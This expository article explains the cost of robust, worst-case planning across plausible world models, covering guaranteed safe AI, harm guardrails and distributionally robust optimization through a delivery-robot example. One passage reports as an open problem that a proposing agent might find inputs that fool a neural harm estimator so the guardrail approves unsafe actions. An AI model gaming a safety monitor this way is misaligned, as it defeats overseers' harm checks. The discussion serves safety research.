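# The price of robustness when AI policies must be safe across all plausible world models

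## What does it mean for a policy to be safe in every plausible world model?

Robust decision-making is the study of how to choose actions when nobody knows exactly how the world will respond. A robust planner looks for a course of action that turns out acceptably under every account of the world that the evidence leaves open, rather than the one that works best under the most likely account. Operations researchers have worked on this approach since the 1970s, and in the 2020s several AI researchers proposed it as a way to keep capable AI systems from causing harm. The price of robustness is the time and opportunity lost to precautions against dangers that turn out not to exist.

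Suppose a delivery robot has to carry a parcel across town in winter. It can go over a steep hill or take a long, flat detour, and its operator does not know how slippery the hill is. A world model gives the probability of each outcome of each action, and the operator has three such models for the hill. The robot slips on 1 percent of crossings if the road is dry, 4 percent if it is wet, and 30 percent if it is covered in black ice.

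A policy is a rule that says what to do in each situation. "Take the hill" is a very simple one. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes on planning with uncertain probabilities, lets a policy depend on the whole history up to the present, so "start up the hill and turn back if the wheels spin" also counts. The reward is a score for how well the task went. Say that the robot earns 10 points for a parcel that arrives over the hill, 8 for one that arrives late by the detour, and nothing if it slips and loses the parcel. The value of a policy in a given model is the reward it earns there on average, which for the hill comes to 9.9 points on a dry road and 7 on black ice. (Over a longer task the value adds up the rewards of all the steps, usually with later ones counting for less.)

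Harm has to be considered separately from on-time delivery, because a skidding robot can knock someone down, and few people would accept that enough on-time deliveries make up for that. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, treat harm as a yes-or-no event to which each world model assigns a probability, and leave open what exactly counts as harmful. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, sketch a definition in which an action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default level and a different action would have led to a better one. They call this only a starting point, since someone still has to choose the default. In the robot example, every slip on the hill will count as harm.

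The operator starts with a rough guess, called the prior, of 60 percent for a dry road, 30 percent for a wet one and 10 percent for ice. Then five other robots cross the hill without slipping. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the probability of five clean crossings under that model (95, 82 and 17 percent) and rescales the results to total 100 percent. This gives the posterior, the probability of each model given the data, which is about 69 percent for dry, 29 percent for wet and 2 percent for ice. The dry road has the most support, so it is the best-estimate model, which operations researchers call the nominal model.

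### Chance within a model and doubt between models

Even an operator who knew the road was dry could not predict whether the robot would slip on a given crossing. It would still slip about once in a hundred trips, and no further study of the road would change that. Whether the road is dry is a different kind of unknown, because the answer is already fixed and a thermometer or a few more crossings could reveal it. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, separate the two mathematically. Each world model may assign only probabilities to outcomes, while the posterior assigns probabilities to the world models themselves. The plausible set, which contains the world models that a policy must allow for, comes only from the posterior.

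We can merge the layers by averaging the models' slip rates, weighted by each model's posterior probability. The average chance of harm on the hill is then 2.5 percent. If the town allows 5 percent per trip, the hill passes on average, even though the chance of harm on black ice is six times the limit.

If the posterior is trustworthy, the average of 2.5 percent is the right figure for a bet on one trip. But every robot crossing the hill that morning uses the same road, so if it is icy, nearly a third of them will slip. Bengio and colleagues make a related point with a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. The committee can outvote that member, but its highest estimate of harm is never lower than that member's. Requiring safety in every plausible model means using that highest estimate.

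### Three ways to draw the set

Whether a policy is safe then depends on which models count as plausible. One method is to include every model close enough to the best estimate. Grand-Clément starts from the observed frequencies of each outcome and includes all probabilities that differ from them by at most a small radius ε. For the robot, a centre of 1 percent and a radius of 3 percentage points make every slip rate from 0 to 4 percent plausible. Black ice is excluded unless the radius grows to 29 points.

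This method assumes that the best estimate is roughly right everywhere. Cohen and Hutter object that nobody can know this without exploring, and that exploring would have to include the failures the robust policy is supposed to avoid. One can answer this objection by widening the radius where observations are few, as Grand-Clément allows. The method then avoids assuming more accuracy than the data support, but where there are no observations, the set contains nearly every possible model.

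A second method keeps only the models with enough posterior probability. Cohen and Hutter add models in order of probability until the set covers more than a fraction β of the posterior. With β at 0.95, the set contains only the dry and wet roads, which together hold 98 percent. With β at 0.99, it also includes ice. Bengio and colleagues instead keep a model if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it. Ice, at 2 percent, is in the set if α is 0.01 and out if α is 0.05. Under both rules the set depends on the prior, so if the designer gave ice too little weight at the start, it may drop out after a few lucky crossings.

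The third method assigns no weights. It uses a set of probability functions that together represent someone's beliefs, which Isaac Levi called a "credal set" and Bas van Fraassen called a representor, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*. An operator with no records from this town might say only that the slip rate is between 1 and 30 percent, and decline to call any figure in that range likelier than another. Levi thought such a refusal could be perfectly clear-headed, arguing that the available evidence sometimes makes any definite number arbitrary, in a passage quoted in the encyclopedia's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*. The method needs no prior over models, but a far-fetched member of the set counts for as much as a likely one, so all the judgement lies in choosing what to include.

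All three methods assume that the true model is inside the set, and this is their most important assumption. If a lorry has spilled oil on the hill and the real slip rate is 60 percent, a guarantee that covers rates up to 30 percent does not apply. For a set built on distance, confidence intervals give some protection against leaving out the true model, but they hold only with a certain probability, and only if the road today behaves like the road that produced the data.

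A set built on a posterior can include the truth only if the truth had some prior probability. Cohen and Hutter argue that this requirement is harmless if the agent considers a large enough class of models, roughly everything that a computer program could approximate, but no one can compute with such a class. Bengio and colleagues prove that the truth stays in their set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the truth. If ice is the truth and has a prior of 10 percent, and the operator accepts a 5 percent risk of ever dropping it, α must be below 0.005. This makes α hard to set, because the right value depends on the prior probability of a model that nobody has yet identified.

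### Two forms of the demand

Write V(π, M) for the value of policy π in world model M. The best-estimate policy is the one with the highest value in the best-estimate model alone. The worst-case policy solves a different problem:

choose π to maximize [ the minimum of V(π, M) over all M in the plausible set ]

The minimum in the brackets is the policy's certified value, the least it will earn on average if the true model is in the set. With only the dry and wet roads in the set, the hill has a certified value of 9.6 points and beats the detour, which earns 8 in any road conditions. Adding an icy road to the set lowers the hill's certified value to 7, so the robot should take the detour. In Cohen and Hutter's scheme, raising β from 0.95 to 0.99 is enough to change the route.

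The other form of the demand leaves reward out of it and sets a safety limit, a ceiling on harm that must hold for every member of the set:

probability of harm under π in M ≤ limit, for all M in the plausible set

Bengio and colleagues turn this into a guardrail, which rejects a proposed action if its probability of harm is above the limit under any model in the set. The two forms can give different results. If the set contains the dry and wet roads and the limit is 2 percent, the hill still has the best certified value, but the guardrail rejects it because the robot slips 4 percent of the time on a wet road.

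Researchers often describe the first form as a game. The planner picks a policy, and then an adversary, called Nature, picks the worst model in the set for that policy. In Grand-Clément's basic version, Nature can't change the model once it is chosen, so the planner can learn about it from what happens. One of his examples has two actions and two plausible models. Only the first action leads to the good state in the first model, and only the second does in the second model. Without memory, the planner can do no better than toss a coin at every turn. With memory, the planner can toss the coin once, observe the resulting state, and from then on repeat whichever action works. This policy does well in both models while acting differently in each, so a policy can be safe in every plausible model and still adapt to what the planner observes.

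### From linear programs to guaranteed safe AI

This requirement was used in linear programming before it was used in AI. A linear program chooses quantities, such as how much of each product a factory should make, within limits on materials and labour. Ordinarily each product uses a known amount of each material. Soyster (1973), in *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming*, replaced the known amounts with sets of possible amounts and accepted a plan only if it stayed within the available resources for every possible amount in those sets.

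Hardly anyone took up the idea for more than two decades. Then Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998), in *Robust Convex Optimization*, developed a general theory in which the constraints must hold for every value of the data in an "uncertainty set". They showed that if this set is an ellipsoid, many such problems can be solved exactly or approximately. Two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui, applied the same reasoning to sequential decisions, where the uncertain data are the probabilities of moving from one state to the next.

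Dalrymple and colleagues brought the demand into AI safety as a general programme, which they call guaranteed safe AI. They argue that tests can reveal dangerous behaviour but can't rule it out, particularly in situations the testers never tried. They want a system to come instead with a quantitative guarantee, which has three parts. The world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the system against the specification, relative to the world model, and produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. For the delivery robot, the world model would cover tyres, road surfaces and pedestrians. The specification might require the chance of hitting someone to stay below one in a million per trip, and the verifier would be a program that tries to prove this for the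 robot's policy.

The world model, the specification and the verifier can each be more or less rigorous. A world model can be anything from an opaque simulator trained on data to a set of equations proven to follow from physics. The strictest option uses no world model and requires the specification to hold in every possible world, which makes the plausible set as large as it can be. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete encoding of everything people might want. Verifiers range from informal testing to proofs short enough for a person to read.

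The formal definition lets a world model return a set of probability distributions for each action, so a single world model can represent an entire plausible set. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this especially for modelling people. Nobody has a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to inspect, but an engineer can list the things a pedestrian might do and require the verifier to check each one.

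They also ask that the world model cover all future effects that bear on the specification and, "if feasible", overapproximate them conservatively. An overapproximation includes everything that can really happen and probably some things that can't. If the model includes pedestrians who dart out faster than anyone can run, a robot that is safe among them is also safe among real pedestrians, but it may have to move very slowly. The qualifier "if feasible" matters because no useful policy passes the check if the overapproximation goes too far.

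One objection is that the world is too complicated for any model to support such guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They add that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then accurate world models must be possible. This last reply seems weaker than the others, because it would show that the AI system can have an accurate model but not that people could inspect or trust it. Bengio, a co-author of the framework paper, writes elsewhere with colleagues that whether and how anyone can realize the programme remains an open question. For driving, the framework includes monitors that check on the road whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and switch the car to a simpler backup system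 if they don't.

### Robustness to altered inputs

Much of the machine-learning literature uses "robustness" differently, to mean resistance to altered inputs. An adversarial image, for example, is a picture that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier mislabels it. The robot's camera software lacks this kind of robustness if a few changed pixels make it label ice as dry asphalt. An engineer can study that failure without a model of the hill, by checking that small changes to the picture never change the label. In Dalrymple and colleagues' terms, this requirement is a specification over inputs and outputs. A statement about whether anyone gets hurt concerns inputs and outcomes, so the verifier needs a world model to check it.

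A robot can have either kind of robustness without the other. For example, its camera may resist every known trick while its operator has no idea how tyres behave on ice. A system needs both kinds when a neural network estimates the probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues list as an unsolved problem that the agent proposing the actions might learn to find inputs for which the network's estimate is too low, so that the guardrail approves actions it ought to reject.

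## How is the price of robustness measured?

Suppose the delivery robot now chooses between two other routes. It has driven the known route hundreds of times, and that route earns 6 points in every plausible model. The new route is a shortcut across a field. It earns 10 points if the ground is firm and 8 if it is rough. If the ground is too soft to carry the robot, the route loses 20 points, because the company has to buy a new robot.

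| | Firm ground | Rough ground | Soft ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior probability | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Value of the new route | 10 | 8 | −20 |
| Value of the known route | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Loss from taking the known route | 4 | 2 | −26 |

The best-estimate model is that the ground is firm, so the best-estimate policy is to take the new route. The worst-case policy is to take the known route, because the known route's lowest value is 6 and the new route's is −20. There are at least four ways to measure what the operator gives up by choosing the known route.

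### Four measures of the loss

Write B for the best-estimate policy, W for the worst-case policy and M₀ for the best-estimate model. The most common measure is the best-estimate price:

V(B, M₀) − V(W, M₀)

For the two routes, the best-estimate price is 10 − 6 = 4. Schwientek, Teichert and colleagues (2025) use this definition for chemical plants in *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* and credit the idea to Bertsimas and Sim, who called it the price of robustness. It is easy to compute because it needs only the values of two policies in one model, but it leaves out every other model. If the probability of soft ground rose from 2 to 40 percent, the best-estimate price would still be 4, as long as firm ground remained the most likely.

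The posterior-average price takes the same difference in every model and weights it by the model's posterior probability P(M):

sum over all M of P(M) × [V(B, M) − V(W, M)]

This gives 0.90 × 4 + 0.08 × 2 − 0.02 × 26 = 3.24. The figure is below 4 mainly because it includes the rare case in which the known route saves the robot. If the probability of soft ground were 20 percent and that of firm ground 72 percent, the figure would be −2.16. The robot would then earn more on average by being cautious, even though the best-estimate price would be unchanged.

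Some researchers instead compare what the best-estimate policy promises with what the worst-case policy guarantees:

V(B, M₀) − [the minimum of V(W, M) over all M in the plausible set]

This gap is also 4 here, but only because the known route earns the same everywhere. If it earned 7 points on firm ground and 6 otherwise, the best-estimate price would fall to 3 and the gap would stay at 4. The gap can never be smaller than the best-estimate price, because it subtracts the cautious policy's worst result, rather than its best-estimate result, from the other policy's predicted result.

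The chemical plants show how much this can matter. Schwientek and colleagues designed a distillation column that had to work in 28 scenarios, which differed in load, feed composition and the behaviour of the chemicals. Its operators could adjust the heating and flow once they knew the scenario. The most expensive robust designs cost at most 0.945 to run, on a scale where the column designed for the best estimate alone cost between 0.902 and 1. But if the best estimate was right and the operators adjusted the settings to suit it, the robust column could also run at 0.902. The gap was therefore about 0.04, while the best-estimate price was zero. For cheaper designs, the best-estimate price was above zero because adjusting the settings couldn't fully make up for the different column.

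The fourth measure is regret, which compares the worst-case policy with the best policy for the true model M*:

[the maximum of V(π, M*) over all policies π] − V(W, M*)

The known route has a regret of 4 on firm ground, 2 on rough ground and 0 on soft ground. Regret is never negative, because no policy can beat the best one for the actual world. The new route has a regret of 26 on soft ground. Averaged over the posterior, regret is 3.76 for the known route and 0.52 for the new one. The posterior-average price is the difference, 3.24. Unlike the known route's regret, this price accounts for the loss that the cautious policy avoids by not taking the new route on soft ground.

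An operator can calculate a policy's regret in each candidate model but can't know which figure applies. Researchers avoid this problem when they build the world themselves. In one experiment, *Duality and Policy Evaluation in Distributionally Robust Bayesian Diffusion Control* (2025) set up a control problem with a hidden parameter and gave the robust planner a prior that did not match it. It then scored each policy by its distance from an "oracle" that was given the parameter.

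All four measures assume that there is only one worst-case policy, but often several have the same certified value. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (2015) has a toy problem in which the planner splits the plausible set into ten parts and makes a plan for each. The first solution guaranteed at least 31 in every part, and the guarantees for the ten parts averaged 32.5. A second round of optimization kept the minimum at 31 and raised the average to 64.3. A price of robustness measured on the first solution would therefore include a loss caused by a careless choice among equally robust solutions.

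### What the loss buys

A price means little without knowing what the planner gets for it. The protection gained is the difference between the lowest values of the two policies:

[the minimum of V(W, M)] − [the minimum of V(B, M)]

For the routes, it is 6 − (−20) = 26. *Robust Maximum Capture Facility Location under Random Utility Maximization Models* (2021), a study of where to open facilities when customers' choices are uncertain, notes that researchers often call these two measurements the "value" and the "price" of robustness. It computes them by testing the ordinary solution in the robust problem and the robust solution in the ordinary one.

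Xu and Mannor's *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes* measures the price of robustness for an owner who must repeatedly decide whether to replace a machine. The owner knows the replacement cost but only a range for the running costs. The policy optimized for the best estimates cost 16.79 if those estimates were right and 29.28 in the worst case. The policy optimized for the worst case cost 18.76 and 25.68, respectively. Choosing the worst-case policy therefore adds 1.97 to the cost if the estimates are right and lowers the worst-case cost by 3.60.

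The price of robustness differs in other problems. *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) studied how to steer a system subject to random disturbances. The robust policy had far lower worst-case costs than the best-estimate policy, especially at large radii, and its costs were hardly any higher when the best estimate was right. In an experiment in *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), by contrast, the robust policy gave up between 0.7 and 2.2 points out of 100, depending on the size of the plausible set. At one of those sizes, it raised the worst case only from 85.46 to 86.62. When the same study restricted the kinds of error that the set could contain, the robust policy gave up nothing. The price seems to be low when some policy does nearly as well as the best one under the best estimate and also does well under the other plausible models,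 but neither of the robot's two routes does both.

*Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that, when a planner scores a task by average reward per step, the gap between the promised and the certified value is at most σH₀, where σ is the radius and H₀ depends on the task. The best-estimate price is never larger than this gap, so the same limit applies to it. The proof also shows that some best-estimate policy has a certified value within σH₀ of the highest possible. If σH₀ is smaller than the error the planner is willing to accept, there is no need to plan robustly.

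*Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2021) proves that a policy optimized for the best-estimate model can do about as badly in its worst-case model as a randomly chosen policy.

Price and protection together measure a policy's performance in only two models, the most likely and the worst. Xu and Mannor object that a worst-case policy may be mediocre in all the models in between. *The Value of Human Expertise* (2026) describes a decision maker with the same worry, who hesitates to use a robust solution because it might do nearly as poorly in other cases as it does in the worst one.

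Robust policies can also protect against bad luck when the model is right. *InFlow* (2026) tested policies for seasonal energy storage on 3,000 simulated paths. When the model was correct, a mildly robust policy raised the average yearly cost by 0.2 percent and lowered the average cost of the worst tenth of years by 4.2 percent. A more robust policy raised the overall average by 4.6 percent and lowered the average for those years by 11.2 percent. In a second simulated world, where the dry season was worse than the model assumed, the extra average cost disappeared and the protection against bad years remained.

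### The break-even probability

How likely must the bad model be before caution pays? Leave out the rough ground for a moment, and let p be the probability that the field is soft. The new route then earns 10(1 − p) − 20p, or 10 − 30p, on average. The known route earns 6. The two are equal when

p = 4/30, or about 13 percent

With only two models, a cautious policy scores L points lower in the good one and G points higher in the bad one. It does better on average when the probability of the bad model is above L / (L + G). Here L is 4 and G is 26. For the hill and the detour, with only dry and icy roads possible, L is 1.9 and G is 1, so the detour does better on average only if the chance of ice is above about 66 percent.

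Putting the rough ground back at 8 percent lowers the break-even point for the field slightly, to 12.8 percent, but the posterior gives soft ground only 2 percent. An operator who trusts the posterior and cares only about the average should therefore take the new route. Choosing the known route needs another justification. The 2 percent could be wrong, but it would have to be too low by a factor of more than six. The −20 could also cover the cost of the robot but leave out something the operator would not trade for points, such as an injury. The choice also depends on the decision rule, since a rule that disregards the least likely 5 percent of the posterior would favour the new route.

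### The optimizer's curse

The calculation so far has treated the 10 points for firm ground as known, but in practice a planner has to estimate them. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that a decision maker who always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is unbiased.

Their simplest example, which Ben-Haim (2019) reprints in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, has three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate has a random error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The decision maker picks the option with the highest estimate, which on average is 0.85. Her average disappointment is therefore 0.85. It rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

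Ben-Haim also gives a short proof for any number of options. The decision maker chooses the option with the highest estimate, so that estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option. The estimate for the truly best option is right on average, and that option is worth at least as much as the chosen one. So the chosen option's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value.

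The effect is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the best option is then more likely to have the highest estimate. With true values of −1, 0 and 1, the decision maker picks the best option 73 percent of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. The original paper reported 0.22, which *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) attributes to a simulation error. Errors that all the options share also weaken the effect, since they raise or lower every estimate together. This matters for planning because policies evaluated in the same world model probably share many of its errors.

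More data make the errors smaller, but *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) points out that the probability of being too optimistic does not shrink to zero as the sample grows.

The curse is likely to make the best-estimate price overstate the loss from robustness. A planner picks the best-estimate policy for its high value in the estimated model, so errors that inflate a policy's value in that model make the planner more likely to pick it. These errors have less influence on the choice of the worst-case policy, because the planner makes that choice by comparing each policy's lowest value across the whole set of models. The best-estimate policy's value in the estimated model is therefore likely to be more inflated than the worst-case policy's, which widens the measured gap between them.

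Suppose the robot could cross the field by ten different paths, each truly worth 7 points, and the operator's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2. On average, the best-looking path will appear to be worth about 10. The known route, which the operator has measured accurately, is worth 6, so the calculated price of taking it is about 4, but the real price is 1. If each path were truly worth 5, the best-looking one would appear to be worth about 8 and the calculated price would be about 2, but the real price would be −1 because the robot would earn 1 point more on the known route.

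*RAAM* (Petrik and Subramanian, 2014) studies planners that simplify a problem by treating similar situations as one. Planning robustly in the simplified model reduced the bound on the loss in the real problem by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight given to a reward one step later. For γ = 0.99, the factor is 100. A smaller bound does not prove that the policy gets more reward, but it shows that planning cautiously in an inaccurate model need not reduce reward in the real problem.

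Smith and Winkler propose treating each estimate as noisy evidence, combining it with a prior, and choosing the option with the best resulting average. If the prior is sound, the expected disappointment is zero. The posterior-average price applies the same idea to world models, which is a good reason to prefer it to the best-estimate price when a posterior is available. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the probabilities.

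Certified values offer another way to measure the price. According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), ordinary decisions "over-promise and underdeliver" while robust ones do the opposite, provided the plausible set contains the truth. That condition can fail. *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity* (2026) tested robust methods on the problem of how much stock to order before demand is known, and found that results were still worse on average than predicted. Letting the plausible set depend on the decision narrowed the gap but took more computing.

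### Costs that the measures leave out

None of the four measures includes the resources needed to find the worst-case policy and support its guarantee, including data. *From Data to Decisions* (2017) defines disappointment as the probability that a decision performs worse on average than predicted, and seeks the smallest number of samples that can certify a limit on it. For the robot, each sample might be a test drive across the field, with some risk of losing the robot. An operator who would otherwise take the known route would gain 3.76 points per trip, on average, from knowing the state of the ground, so a test isn't worth running for a single trip if it loses more points than that.

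Robust optimization can also take a lot of computation. Schwientek and colleagues needed almost seven and a half hours to optimize their column against all 28 scenarios at once. Adding scenarios only when they were the worst for some cost or constraint produced the same designs in about 19 minutes. Such shortcuts are not always available. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* warns that splitting the plausible set into parts, as its toy problem does, multiplies the number of variables and constraints by the number of parts, which may make a problem with a few hundred whole-number variables impossible to solve in practice.

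Finally, building the models also costs money. In a passage that Ben-Haim reprints, Smith and Winkler imagine a $50,000 analysis in a case where working out the true values would cost millions. Robust planning requires a set of models and a defensible reason for which ones to include, though Xu and Mannor say people often choose the set by some ad hoc criterion. For a single parcel, the 4 points at stake would not justify a proper survey of the field, but a company that sends robots across it every day could spread the expense over thousands of trips.

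## How does the loss grow as the set of models widens?

An operator who considers only a dry road, where the robot slips on 1 percent of crossings, can promise an average of 9.9 points for the hill. If she also allows for a slip rate of 2 percent, then 5, then 20, she must promise less each time. How quickly the promise shrinks depends partly on how she measures the distance between two models.

For single decisions, this question is studied in distributionally robust optimization, which looks for the decision with the best average result under the worst probability distribution in a set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the field to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock to order when the seller knows only the mean and variance of demand. Scarf's set contains every distribution with that mean and variance, including some that plenty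 of data would rule out. Researchers later turned to sets that contain every distribution within an adjustable radius of the best estimate. At a radius of zero, the set contains only the best estimate, and the robust problem becomes the ordinary one.

### Distance and loss for a single policy

Suppose for now that the robot always takes the hill, and earns 10 points for a clean crossing and 0 for a slip. The loss is this policy's value in the best-estimate model, 9.9, minus its certified value.

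The total variation distance between two models is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. For the hill, this is the difference between the two slip rates. Moving from the best estimate to a model at distance r means taking a share r of the probability away from some outcomes and giving it to others. Nature does the most damage by taking it from the best outcomes and giving it to the worst one, so

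loss ≤ r × (highest reward − lowest reward)

With a range of 10 points and a radius of 0.05, the hill loses 0.5 points. The bound is exact here because nearly all the probability starts on the best outcome. Kuhn and colleagues also give the exact worst case for other rewards, in which the best share r of the outcomes is replaced with the worst possible outcome. If every reward between 0 and 10 were equally likely, the loss at a radius of 0.5 would be 3.75 points, while the bound is 5.

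The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which comes from information theory, compares probabilities by their ratios. If the best estimate gives outcome i the probability qᵢ and another model gives it pᵢ, the divergence is

sum over all i of pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, proves that for small radii

loss ≈ √(2 × r × variance of the reward)

where the variance is the one in the best-estimate model. To see why, let Nature change each probability by a relative amount fᵢ, so that pᵢ = qᵢ(1 + fᵢ). When the changes are small, the divergence is about half the average of fᵢ², so the standard deviation of the changes can be at most about √(2r). The loss comes from a correlation between the changes and the rewards, and it can't exceed the product of their standard deviations. Nature reaches that limit by making each change proportional to how far the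 outcome's reward falls below the average.

On the hill the variance is 0.99, so the formula gives a loss of 0.14 points at a radius of 0.01. The exact loss is 0.17, because a set of that radius includes slip rates up to 2.7 percent. Lam's next term, which depends on how lopsided the rewards are, adds 0.03 and removes nearly all of the error. The square-root formula therefore underestimates the loss when bad outcomes are rare and severe. If the reward follows a bell curve, Kuhn and colleagues show that the formula is exact at every radius.

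*Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL* (2026) uses the formula in a learning algorithm that subtracts the square-root term from the ordinary average instead of searching for the worst model.

When the Kullback-Leibler radius is small, the loss grows with its square root, so the first quarter of the radius accounts for half the loss. Much of this steep initial rise comes from measuring the radius by the divergence, which grows with the square of the changes in probability. Quadrupling the radius therefore only doubles the changes that Nature can make. For this reason, Lam suggests the square root of the divergence as the correct scale.

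The third measure, the Wasserstein distance, takes account of how far apart the outcomes are. Think of each model's probabilities as a pile of earth. The distance between two models is the least work that would turn one pile into the other, counting the amount of earth times how far it travels. If the reward changes by at most L points per unit of distance, a number that mathematicians call its Lipschitz constant, then

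loss ≤ r × L

Suppose a parcel loses 0.1 points for every minute it is late, and the operator allows for models whose arrival times differ from the estimate by 5 minutes on average. The loss is then at most 0.5 points. The bound is useless if the reward drops suddenly. If a customer pays nothing for a parcel that arrives after noon, a one-second delay can eliminate the whole reward, so L, the maximum rate at which the reward changes with arrival time, is infinite.

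Kuhn and colleagues point out that these deductions work like the penalties added in machine learning to prevent overfitting. A Kullback-Leibler set penalizes decisions whose rewards vary a lot, and a Wasserstein set penalizes decisions whose rewards change steeply. Total variation is a special case of the Wasserstein distance in which any two different outcomes are one unit apart.

### Dangers missing from the estimate

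Suppose a landslide on the hill would destroy the robot, a loss of 20 points, but nobody has ever recorded one. An operator who estimates probabilities from past frequencies will give a landslide a probability of zero. Any model that gives it a positive probability then has an infinite Kullback-Leibler divergence, because the formula divides by that zero, so the set excludes the model however large the radius is.

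*Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) criticizes such sets for leaving out relevant distributions. The review *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) explains that a Kullback-Leibler set can only remove scenarios from the estimate, while a total variation set can also add them. If landslides are on the list of possible outcomes, a total variation set with a radius of 0.02 includes a model in which a landslide has a probability of 2 percent. The range of rewards is now 30 points, so the loss is 0.02 × 30 = 0.6.

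If the operator replaces the zero with a landslide probability of one in a million, a Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.01 lets Nature raise it to about 0.16 percent, more than 1,500 times the estimate. The result therefore depends heavily on whether someone thought to list landslides.

This also limits what we can infer from a low price of robustness. If the best-estimate model gave a clean crossing probability 1, the variance of the reward would be zero, and so would the loss at every Kullback-Leibler radius. The calculated price of robustness would be lowest when the model's predictions were most certain, even if that certainty was mistaken.

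A Wasserstein set can include a landslide that nobody has seen, but the farther a landslide is from the outcomes in the estimate, the less probability the set allows it. If it is 100 units from a clean crossing, a radius of 1 allows it a probability of at most 1 percent. At 10 units, the same radius allows up to 10 percent. In a numerical test, *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* found the worst cases from a Wasserstein set more realistic than those from a divergence-based one. This seems most convincing where the distance between outcomes has a natural unit, such as minutes or kilograms, but the distance between a late parcel and a landslide is hard to quantify.

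### Where caution costs most

A planner can respond to a wider set of models by changing policy. Suppose the robot has a third route, a side street with soft verges, where a slip loses only 4 points because the parcel survives. This route earns 9.1 points in the best-estimate model. The operator now allows the slip rates on the hill and the side street to exceed their estimates by up to the radius.

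| Radius | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified value of the hill | 9.9 | 8.9 | 7.9 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Certified value of the side street | 9.1 | 8.7 | 8.3 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| Certified value of the detour | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Highest certified value | 9.9 | 8.9 | 8.3 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Best-estimate price | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The highest certified value falls by 1 point over the first step, then by 0.6, 0.3 and 0 over the next three. Each route loses value at a steady rate, but as the radius grows the planner switches to routes that lose it more slowly.

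The same happens in linear problems with many uncertain numbers. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2007), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, describe sets that contain every list of numbers within a given distance of the best estimate, where any norm can serve as the measure of distance. Guarding against the whole set then means deducting

radius × exposure

where exposure measures how strongly the decision depends on the uncertain numbers. (Mathematicians compute it with what they call the dual norm.) When the uncertain numbers affect the reward, the certified value of each decision is a straight line that slopes down as the radius grows. The planner always picks the highest line, and the upper edge of a collection of straight lines is convex, meaning that a falling edge can only become flatter.

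For the three distances between probability models, a single policy's certified value may not be a straight line in the radius, but it is still convex. An equal mixture of the policy's worst models at two different radii lies within the halfway radius, and the policy's value in that mixture is the average of the two worst values. The certified value at the halfway radius is therefore no higher than that average, as convexity requires.

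The best-estimate price, by contrast, rises in jumps. It stays at zero until the radius reaches 0.133, when the robot switches to the side street and the price jumps to 0.8. At 0.275 the robot switches to the detour and the price jumps to 1.9. The two routes have the same certified value at a switch, so each jump equals the radius times the reduction in exposure. The second jump is 0.275 × 4 = 1.1.

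Widening the radius from 0 to 0.1 therefore causes a large loss by one measure and none by the other. It lowers only the score the operator promises. The robot still takes the hill and averages 9.9 points if the estimate is right, so the best-estimate price is the better guide to what it will earn in that case.

### A budget for errors

Many plans depend on a long list of uncertain numbers. Suppose a van carries 100 parcels, each listed at 10 kg but possibly up to 1 kg heavier or lighter. Soyster's method requires the load to stay within the van's limit whatever the parcels weigh within that range, so the driver has to leave 100 kg spare. If the errors are independent, she will almost never need that much, because heavy and light parcels mostly cancel out.

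In their 2004 paper *The Price of Robustness*, Bertsimas and Sim let the planner choose how many of the numbers may take their worst values at once. They call this number the budget of uncertainty and write it as Γ. For the van, the constraint becomes

total listed weight + sum of the Γ largest possible errors ≤ weight limit

The second part is the protection term. In a general linear problem, the possible error for item j is the most its coefficient can be off by, times the amount of j in the plan. The plan has to work whichever Γ of these errors occur. A budget of Γ = 0 gives the ordinary problem, and Γ = n, where n is the number of uncertain coefficients, gives Soyster's. Γ doesn't have to be a whole number.

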